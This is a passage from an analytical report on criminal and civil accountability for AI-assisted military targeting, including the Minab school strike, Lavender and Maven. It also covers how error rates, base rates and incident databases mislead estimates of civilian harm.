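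An AI recommendation can help either side in a criminal trial. The defence can cite it as the reason the accused honestly believed the target was lawful. Automation bias makes that belief more credible, because a person who trusts a machine too much may not notice any risk. The prosecution can argue that the accused knew of the risk if the screen showed a low score, a warning about old data or a known error rate. The court can't tell what the screen showed until someone produces the log.

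Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they "should have known" about those crimes. Just Security describes a test that is harder to meet, knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Even under the "should have known" test, a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit crimes, so if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, the commander isn't liable on this basis.

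Prosecutors have been reluctant to blame commanders for acting on bad information. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy. It recommended against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, and against pursuing senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. A commander who relied on an official AI system would make the same argument, but the argument would be weaker if the commander had been told how often the system was wrong.

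### Knowingly accepting an error rate

The Israeli army reportedly approved Lavender's lists knowing that about one in ten people marked as militants was not one. Critics argue that using a system with a known error rate like this is reckless by definition, because the commander knows of the risk and accepts it.

The argument is stronger for a campaign than for a single strike. If each target has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a civilian, the chance that 50 strikes target at least one civilian is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. A commander who approves all 50 can be practically certain of attacking a civilian by mistake, and so might meet even the Rome Statute's requirement of knowledge.

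One objection is that courts judge attacks one at a time. For each house, the commander believed that the target was probably a militant, and knowing that a list contains mistakes is different from intending to hit a particular civilian. A prosecutor could answer by treating approval of the whole list as the criminal act. That approach would be new, and the charge would be hard to prove without records connecting the list to individual strikes.

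A more serious objection is that every method of choosing targets makes mistakes. If knowing the error rate made a commander guilty, armies could protect themselves by never measuring it, and an officer who relied on an untested human analyst would be safer from prosecution than one who had tested the software. The law also sets no figure for how much doubt is tolerable. A 10 per cent chance of error might be defensible in a strike on a rocket crew about to fire on a town, when waiting would lead to deaths, but not in a strike on a junior militant asleep at home.

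These objections defeat the argument that the error rate alone proves the crime, but they are weaker against an argument based on the missing check. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and a risk is hard to justify if a few more minutes with a fresh source would have removed much of it. On this argument, a commander who measured a 10 per cent error rate and then required independent verification would be in a good legal position, but one who then cut the review to a few seconds would not. Refusing to measure the error rate wouldn't be safe either, since deliberate ignorance of a system's reliability is difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify.

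### The analyst and the operator

The people who handle a target file are responsible for their own acts, but few of them see enough of it to form a criminal intent. A sailor who launches a cruise missile, for example, receives only coordinates, and an analyst who accepts a false label may have had no reason to question it. The Rome Statute also excuses a subordinate who obeys an order to trust the software, provided that the subordinate was legally bound to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and that the order was not manifestly unlawful.

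Military discipline is more realistic. Just Security recommends using Article 92 of the American military code, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but need not prove that the accused intended to hit a school. The duty comes from American targeting doctrine, which requires current data and instructs officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting inherited labels.

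It is hard to tie the duty to a particular person. At Minab, someone familiar with the process could say only which agency was "probably" responsible for the database entry. Article 92 also applies only to people subject to military law, and many of the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts are civilians. Lawyers reviewed the targets too, but lawyers who start from a false classification will normally approve the target. Just Security regards this as a sign that the failure was systemic.

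Software logs might show that a warning never appeared on the analyst's screen, which could help the analyst, or that the analyst closed the warning, which could help a prosecutor.

The usual outcome is administrative discipline. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing at least 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members and charged none of them with a crime. Its investigators accepted that some of them had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that they had not committed a war crime because they didn't know they were attacking a hospital.

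### What the UN mission concluded about Minab

Applying the usual UN test of reasonable grounds, the UN mission on Iran concluded that the United States had committed the crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The finding is in paragraph 126 of the mission's report, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Some news reports and commentary suggested instead that the mission had accused the United States of attacking a school on purpose.

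In March 2026 the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said that Israel had committed the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object" when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). The mission's different wording for Minab must have been deliberate.

The mission based its finding on recklessness. According to the report, the United States aimed at the building while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The same article, a Reuters story, says that American intelligence had placed a senior Iranian commander at the site, a claim Reuters later withdrew. The corrected version (Le Poidevin, 2026), which has the same title, refers instead to the school's closeness to the Revolutionary Guard's naval complex. The correction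 matters in law because a hurried check could be justified by a fleeting chance to hit a commander but not by the presence of a long-standing naval base.

The legal commentators mostly agree that somebody failed to take the required precautions. They differ on whether the failure was criminal.

| Source | Breach of the law of war | War crime |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security, March | Yes, at least in the failure to verify | Unlikely without proof that someone knew |
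| Human Rights Watch, March | Yes, not "a blameless mistake" | Possible, if those responsible were reckless |
| Asser Institute, March | Serious failures of precaution | Hard to deny that planners at least accepted the risk |
| UN mission, September | Yes | Yes, on reasonable grounds |

Bo makes the boldest of the three arguments from March. She accepts that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failure here so obvious that it is difficult to believe the planners didn't accept the risk. This inference is legitimate but risky, because the more obvious the school looks in satellite images, the easier it is to believe that nobody looked at them, and a person who didn't look may have been negligent rather than reckless.

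Later evidence supports her conclusion better than the images do. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Just Security had written in March that command responsibility was unlikely without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned of the misclassification. A general warning about old intelligence is less specific than that, but it suggests that someone knew of a risk and went ahead.

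Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, published in Opinio Juris, finds the mission's analysis unconvincing and thinks the mission could have said more to support it. But Rona has "no doubt" that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes in the conflict.

The mission's choice of crime, indiscriminate attack, is open to challenge. Lawyers usually call an attack indiscriminate when it isn't aimed at a particular military target, or when the weapon can't be confined to one. The mission's other American case, a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd that Central Command denies carrying out, involved missiles that scattered tungsten pellets over a residential area. At Minab, precise missiles hit the intended building. The obvious charge there is an intentional attack on a civilian object, but that would require proof that someone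 knew what the building was. The mission can reply that the protocol's definition of an indiscriminate attack includes attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, and that a missile aimed at a school fits that description. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so the mission's finding depends on customary law.

American officials have offered little legal defence. They say that the military follows the law of armed conflict, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. That is a defence to a charge of intentional attack but not to one of recklessness. A better defence would be that officers relied on an official classification of a building beside a real naval base, and that nobody who approved the strike knew about the school. If true, this would probably defeat a charge under the Rome Statute. It is a much weaker defence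 to a claim that the United States failed to take precautions, because the building was fixed, commercial images showed its change of use, and the United States chose when to start the war. On the public evidence, a breach of the duty to verify is well supported. Whether there was also a crime depends on what particular commanders saw, and the Pentagon holds the records of that.

The mission had no American records, and Hossain told the Human Rights Council that "further investigation is needed", according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission's report isn't binding, though AP notes that it could eventually support cases in international courts. The International Criminal Court is an unlikely venue because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. If Iran accepted the court's jurisdiction to pursue the United States, it could expose its own officials to prosecution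 for what the mission called crimes against humanity.

### The software company and the model developer

Palantir built Maven, and Anthropic supplied a language model that ran inside it. A claimant suing Palantir would have to show that the platform had a defect, that the defect caused the deaths and that no special defence applies. A false database entry supplied by the customer would be a weak basis for a claim, unless the platform hid the entry's age or a warning attached to it. A claimant suing Anthropic would also have to show that the model produced or repeated the error, and that neither Palantir's software nor an officer's instructions introduced it. Bo considered Claude unlikely to be the main cause at Minab.

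Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a language model might output. The last condition gives developers a good reason to disclose error rates. If Anthropic told the Pentagon what Claude could not do reliably, the warning would help Anthropic in court. Crootof says that contractors' protection from product liability leaves taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians to bear the consequences of defects.

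The closest precedent also involves Iran and a computerised weapon system. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label, which Crootof attributes to automation bias. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the whole case, holding that the law's protection for combat activities covered the companies too. Courts have since disagreed about how far that protection extends to contractors.

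No court is publicly known to have held a company liable because its AI contributed to a death in a military strike. Contractors have lost cases over what their employees did. In 2024, for example, a Virginia jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis abused at Abu Ghraib prison, in a suit against CACI, a contractor that had supplied interrogators. Unlike those plaintiffs, who could describe what people did to them, the family of someone killed in an air strike would have to explain what happened inside classified software.

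Executives can be prosecuted, but companies seldom are, and the International Criminal Court can try only individuals. In 1946 a British military court convicted two suppliers of the poison gas Zyklon B because they knew the camps were using it to kill people. Selling a system that sometimes makes mistakes is very different, but it would be more similar if a supplier kept supplying an army after learning that it was using the product to attack civilians deliberately.

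### Why victims seldom win, and what they receive

The United States can't be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence by government employees but excludes claims that arise from combat activities in wartime or in a foreign country. Both exclusions would bar a claim by a family in Minab. Suing an officer personally doesn't avoid the problem, because the government can usually take the officer's place as defendant.

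Judges have also declined to review targeting decisions. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the US government linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the elected branches. In 2017 the same court relied on that ruling to dismiss a suit by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a drone strike. Proof that software chose the wrong target wouldn't help such plaintiffs, because the court won't consider whether a strike was a mistake.

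In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a walled farm compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. Under that approach, missing records count against the state, so a state that couldn't reconstruct an AI recommendation might be held liable for that reason alone.

Most victims can hope only for a condolence payment, which the American military makes without admitting liability. After the Kunduz hospital attack, it paid about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments worldwide, but the Pentagon made none in 2020. Commanders decide whether to offer a payment, and the law requires them to find that the recipient is friendly to the United States. That condition could exclude parents in Minab who work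 for the Revolutionary Guard, even though their children were civilians. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family lived in an allied country, but two years after his death they had received a letter of condolence and no payment.

Governments have obtained much more compensation than families could. The United States paid $4.5 million for the people killed and injured in the Chinese embassy, and a further $28 million for the building. In 1996 it settled Iran's case over the airliner at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims. The embassy and airliner payments were officially voluntary. Iran's case relied partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since abandoned, so Iran would find it harder to sue over Minab. The UN mission has called for full compensation for Minab's victims, and Human Rights Watch says a government that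 is responsible also owes rehabilitation.

### The rules under negotiation

No treaty specific to military AI was in force in early December 2026. The longest-running talks are in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

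Even if the Geneva talks produce a treaty, it might not cover the cases described here. The group's draft definition concerns systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, and a person reportedly approved the attack in every one of these cases. Decision-support systems come up mainly in looser forums. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, affirming that international law applies to the technology, and arranged further discussions for 2026. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

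A declaration launched by the United States in 2023 covers decision-support software as well as weapons. It asks states to train users to resist automation bias and to use military AI whose methods and data their armed forces can audit, which would help investigators. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but it creates no legal obligations and gives victims no right to see an audit. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. For now, the main binding rule on checking an AI recommendation is the duty to verify targets in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states agreed in 1977.

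## Estimating how often consequential errors happen

The duty to verify applies to each attack, but a government deciding whether to keep a targeting system also needs to know how often the system's mistakes kill people. No army has published that rate. Tests, leaks and press investigations have produced other error rates, which people often quote as if they measured deaths.

### Four rates that people confuse

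Suppose a system marks 10,000 objects as military targets in a month and is wrong about 1,000 of them. Reviewers reject 800 of the wrong ones and, for simplicity, none of the right ones. The army then attacks a quarter of the approved targets, and 20 of its attacks on wrongly marked objects kill civilians.

| Rate | Count in the example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per output | 1,000 wrong out of 10,000 marked | 10% |
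| Errors that survive review | 200 wrong out of 9,200 approved | 2.2% |
| Errors acted on | 50 false targets out of 2,300 attacked | 2.2% |
| Errors that kill | 20 fatal mistakes out of 2,300 attacks | 0.9% |

This system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but its errors kill civilians in fewer than one attack in 100. A critic could truthfully cite the first figure and the manufacturer the second.

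The share of errors stays at 2.2 per cent between approval and attack only because the army in the example attacks true and false targets equally often. Fighters hide, while civilians who don't know they are on a list mostly don't, so a real army might find and attack a larger share of the false targets than of the true ones.

Published accuracy figures nearly always measure errors per output, as do the general hallucination rates of language models. To estimate deaths from these figures, a researcher would need to know how many errors reviewers caught, how many of the remaining targets the army attacked, and who was there at the time. Regulators can divide driverless car crashes by miles driven, but no army publishes the number of strikes that AI supported. Central Command could not tell The Independent whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed al-Rawi.

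The table also leaves out anything the software fails to mark. If a system misses children in a courtyard, they may die in an attack on a real target even though the target list contains no errors.

### Why an accurate system can produce a bad list

The formula for precision is:

precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

In a hypothetical city of one million adults, 2 per cent are fighters. Software flags 90 per cent of the 20,000 fighters and 1 per cent of the 980,000 civilians, which produces a list of 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. About 35 per cent of the 27,800 people on the list are civilians, so its precision is about 65 per cent.

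The same software classifies 98.8 per cent of the city's adults correctly. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, which is high because most adults are civilians and the software identifies nearly all of them correctly.

The list is bad because fighters are rare. If *b* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, then precision is *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If fighters made up 10 per cent of the city, only 9 per cent of the same software's flags would be wrong. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would find that about 1 per cent of its flags were wrong. So readers can infer little about a target list's accuracy from a test result unless the tester also reports how common real targets were in the test.

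To lower the error rate on the original list to 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut false flags from one civilian in 100 to about one in 500.

If the 10 per cent error rate from the Israeli army's sample held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak, 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. In a territory with a little over a million adults, that would be roughly one civilian adult in 300.

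It is a strong assumption that the error rate stayed the same, because the army's threshold changed. If the true rate was 20 per cent, 7,400 names on the list were wrong. Both this number and the earlier estimate count people wrongly marked, whether or not they were attacked.

### Where Maven's accuracy figures come from

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. These are still the most often quoted figures, but articles that repeat them differ on what the software was trying to identify. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to objects in general and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. The Kyiv Independent refers to identifying a tank and gives the low figure as 30 per cent in snow.

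If 60 per cent is the share of tanks that Maven recognised, the other 40 per cent were mostly missed tanks, which are a problem for the army rather than for civilians. Civilians are at risk when the software labels a tractor as a tank, and a recognition rate for tanks doesn't measure how often that happens.

The human analysts in the 2024 figures worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had made a similar comparison before. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, gave a precision of 44 per cent for AI alone and about 85 per cent for people alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. The human scores from 2021 and 2024 are close enough to suggest similar tests. If so, the software improved from 44 to about 60 per cent while the human score stayed about the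 same, and the software has had more than two years since the 2024 figures to improve further.

The earliest numbers vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017 to label people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, was about 80 per cent accurate a week into its combat trials. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book as reporting that the first generation of models scored below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Both accounts can be true of the same software, so an official seeking more money for the programme and an opponent seeking to close it could each have cited an accurate number.

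No one has shown that a separate figure, 25 per cent accuracy at 90 per cent confidence, has anything to do with Maven. It comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried in its news digest that December. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, was describing an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well when the Air Force first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

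The program was right perhaps a quarter of the time in the new conditions, but its confidence was still 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Simpson, who blamed the training data. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so we can't tell from it which of these changes the program failed to handle. The result also isn't a typical error rate for military AI, because Simpson chose the example to illustrate a failure.

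The lesson about confidence remains more relevant than the number. A model's confidence score is based on what it learned in training, and the score can stay high even when the input is unlike the training data. An army that wants to rely on these scores has to check them again in each new theatre.

### Newer tests measure other things

No newer accuracy rate for Maven is public. Officials now mostly talk about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes during an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). The agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's computer vision as highly accurate.

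The agency probably has newer figures. According to MeriTalk, Whitworth said it had drawn up formal criteria for evaluating such models, with a standard "model card" summarising each one, and had accredited two models, one of them from its Maven programme. Publishing a card would be the quickest way to replace the 2024 figures.

Even an excellent score for recognising objects would be weak evidence that a model can tell fighters from civilians. A model can correctly identify a man, a pickup truck and a long metal tube in a picture without being able to determine whether the man is a fighter or a plumber. Whitworth said in Defense One (2025) that to tell a combatant from a non-combatant, "you need to have layers" of data.

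The best recent test results come from a series of Air Force experiments in 2025, in which software and human staff planned how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons they were given. In the second experiment, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who spoke for the project, described the mistakes as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, but TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes some options as bad or nonsensical.

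Neither article gives the share of plans that failed. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. The teams in the second had only two weeks to write their software, so its failures are weak evidence of how a finished product would perform. The errors in both experiments were in planning attacks on targets that someone else had already chosen. A plan with the wrong sensor might miss or hit the house next door, but the tests didn't examine whether the target had been correctly identified.

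### The case that AI reduces harm

The strongest public evidence in favour of AI comes from the same 2021 test in which the software did so badly alone. When analysts used it to find where to look and then checked what it had found, they were right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for people working without it. The work also took about an hour instead of more than five.

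The result also shows how much review can contribute. If software with 44 per cent precision flags 100 objects, 44 are real targets and 56 are false. If analysts kept all 44 real targets and their final list was 95 per cent correct, they must have rejected about 54 of the false ones. Checking that well is a real safeguard, but if tired analysts approve whatever they see, more than half the list will be wrong.

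O'Callaghan was promoting the programme, and the article doesn't say how many images the test used or who decided the right answers. The analysts were also searching satellite pictures in an exercise, without a commander demanding targets. Still, the explanation is plausible, because someone who no longer has to search 700 square kilometres of imagery can spend the time examining a few small parts of it carefully.

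Whether that would save lives depends on how the army uses the extra time. In the test, errors per target fell to about a third while analysts worked more than five times as fast. If they used all the extra time to clear more targets, total errors would rise by more than half. If they cleared the same number of targets and spent some of the extra time checking them, total errors would fall by at least two-thirds.

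So far, armies have mostly chosen more targets. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. It adds that the ability to cross-check those targets is eroding. With five times as many targets, the error rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of mistakes the same.

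Another argument is that AI could give armies information they lack about civilians. No-strike lists go out of date, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how software could add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers, which come in too many formats for people to review by hand in time. Maven already outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue on its map. This is a good use of AI, and after Minab it is hard to argue that armies don't need it. But the article features a Palantir product and describes what it could do, so it is closer to a case for the product than a test of it.

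CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, partly because users can check the labels its AI assigns. This shows only that the software lets users check them. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In the reply that Bot Mutiny summarises, the company gave no figures for civilians protected.

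An army could settle much of this by giving the same old target files to teams with and without the software, allowing both the same time per file, and comparing how many known civilian sites each team approved. The 2021 test came close, but it scored how well people found military objects, not how well they spared everything else.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published the first attempt to measure the effect on deaths in a real campaign. Maven had reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, when American special forces were stationed there. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that month.

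| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could still have contributed to those 35 deaths, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

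The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could be due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap that wide would still appear in roughly one comparison out of four.

American policy also changed during the same years. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities" for at least 180 days. Before that, American forces generally needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that for most of Barack Obama's presidency, American forces could attack suspected members of al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States, whereas the new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member. The Trump administration also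 let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. The Intercept (2019) reported that American attacks in Somalia had at least tripled under Trump, attributing the same rise to the president rather than to an algorithm.

The directive came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes nine months of looser rules. Monthly figures would help to separate their effects. The share of strikes that harmed civilians should have risen from the spring of 2017 if the rules were the main cause, or from December if Maven was. This test has a weakness, because nearly two years later Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, would not say whether the designation was still in force.

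No one outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes used Maven, either. If only 20 did, even a large effect would be hard to detect across all 153. The low accuracy scores from Manson's book may not apply to Somalia, because they come from new terrain. Maven's developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software may have worked better there than elsewhere. But Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which doesn't suggest careful testing.

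The casualty data are also uncertain. Airwars' minimum estimates add up to 104 deaths over the four years, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the toll of the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out. The study therefore seems to include some strikes less clearly attributed to the United States. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' attacks to the United States. Its main example is a jump in 2023, well after the study period, but the same problem could affect earlier years to a smaller degree.

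Official figures are no better. In early 2020, Africa Command still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child near El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). By that count, there were no civilian casualties before Maven and two after it. The Pentagon investigated the El Buur strike and concluded that its forces had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The strike happened four months after Maven arrived, so its file would be a good place to start looking for the software's logs.

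Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to officials who say that it did. This does not show that Maven made things worse, because the comparison could not have detected a modest benefit. If Maven had prevented one mistaken strike in five, the change in the rules could easily have hidden the improvement. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions while the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it.

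A similar study of the present campaign would have even less evidence to work with, because Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The United States had carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

### What incident databases count

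Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI, but counting their entries can count the same event more than once. The strike on the school in Minab, for example, has at least three AI-written entries in the OECD's monitor: *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* and one on Project Maven. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* covers the same strike.

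| Entry | AI system named | What it says AI did | Deaths given | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI Targeting Error" | Claude, "reportedly" | "Caused" the error | 165–180 | Hazard |
| OECD, "AI-Assisted Targeting" | Maven | "Contributed to" the attack | Over 175 | Incident |
| OECD, "US Military Uses Palantir" | Maven | "Directly contributed" to the strike | None for the school | Incident |
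| AI Incident Database | Maven and Claude | "Reportedly implicated" | At least 150 | Incident, with AI as main cause |

Adding up the OECD entries would give at least 340 deaths for a strike that killed about 157 people. Removing duplicates by system name would not fix this, because Claude is blamed in one entry and Maven in the others.

The Claude entry is inconsistent. According to its summary, an AI system caused a fatal error, but the explanation of its label reads "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The entry lists six articles, nearly all from Italian outlets in mid-March 2026. Most concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or AI companies' efforts to prevent misuse, and according to the monitor, only one mentions a targeting error that killed civilians. The software seems to have taken the headline from that article and the label from the others. Anyone who filtered the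 monitor for incidents would therefore miss the entry with the strongest claim about AI.

The AI Incident Database is more careful. It has a named editor, covers the strike in a single entry, and uses "purportedly" and "reportedly" where the evidence is thin. But software also assigns each entry to categories, and it lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk for this one, even though one of the entry's two sources is a Guardian article whose headline calls the truth "far more worrying" than the story that AI was to blame. A researcher who downloaded only the categories would not see that AI's role is in doubt.

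Report dates can also mislead. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* records the Barisha strike as first reported on 19 November 2026, although Manson had described Maven's part in it in her book earlier that year. The entry belongs to a register that finds its cases through news feeds. A chart of such entries by report date would place this 2019 incident in 2026, and many strikes from 2026 may not appear until the 2030s. The register does quote the exact sentence behind each main fact and mark the evidence as press reporting only. Both practices would be worth adopting in the OECD's monitor.

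These databases record what journalists wrote about, so even with better editing they could not measure how often errors happen. A strike on a school full of children gets several entries, while a strike on a family in a remote district may get none. The databases also do not count AI-assisted strikes that harmed nobody. They are useful for finding cases to investigate, if the investigator goes back to the original reporting.

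### What it proves to find no cases

No military has confirmed a death from an AI error, but how reassuring this is depends on how many strikes have been properly examined.

Suppose the true share of strikes with a fatal AI error is *p*, and investigators examine *n* strikes chosen at random. The chance that they find no such error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they find none, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

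| Random strikes examined, no AI error found | Rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Airwars tracked 1,000 incidents of harm in the 2026 war with Iran. If investigators picked 50 of them at random, read every log and found no AI error, the upper bound on the error rate would be 6 per cent. AI errors could still have contributed to up to about 60 of the 1,000 incidents.

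The rule assumes that investigators would recognise an AI error if there was one. So the hundreds of American assessments that Airwars researchers have read can't go straight into the formula, because the assessors weren't looking for AI errors. If each assessment has a chance *d* of detecting an AI error, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). If 300 assessments each had a one-in-ten chance of detecting an error and none found one, the rate could still be as high as 10 per cent. If they had no chance of detecting one, they provide no information about the rate.

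The sample also has to be random. Outsiders know most about strikes that killed many people, had a famous target or attracted a persistent journalist. These strikes may involve AI more or less often than others, and we can't correct for the difference without some information about the strikes nobody examined. For the same reason, a handful of known cases proves that such errors can happen but can't provide a rate.

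Even a good estimate of the error rate per strike would not reliably predict the number of deaths, because a few strikes cause most of them. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), more than 140 of the 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon accepted from three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 came from two of them. The strike on Minab killed more civilians than Airwars' minimum count for all 217 strikes in the Somalia study. A random sample of 100 strikes could easily miss the deadliest one, so auditors should examine every strike with a high death toll and a random sample of the rest.

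The Pentagon could do this now for any strikes whose logs it has kept. If it examined 300 randomly chosen strikes and found no fatal AI error, it could say with some confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would have meant about ten strikes with a fatal AI error on the first day of the war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets.

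## How AI errors are investigated in vehicles and medicine

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have five days to report a serious crash to the government, and makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. Armies have no such deadline when their software helps pick a target. Investigators have reconstructed a driverless car's mistake to a fraction of a second, but reports about medical devices seldom establish whether the software made an error.

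### The death of Elaine Herzberg

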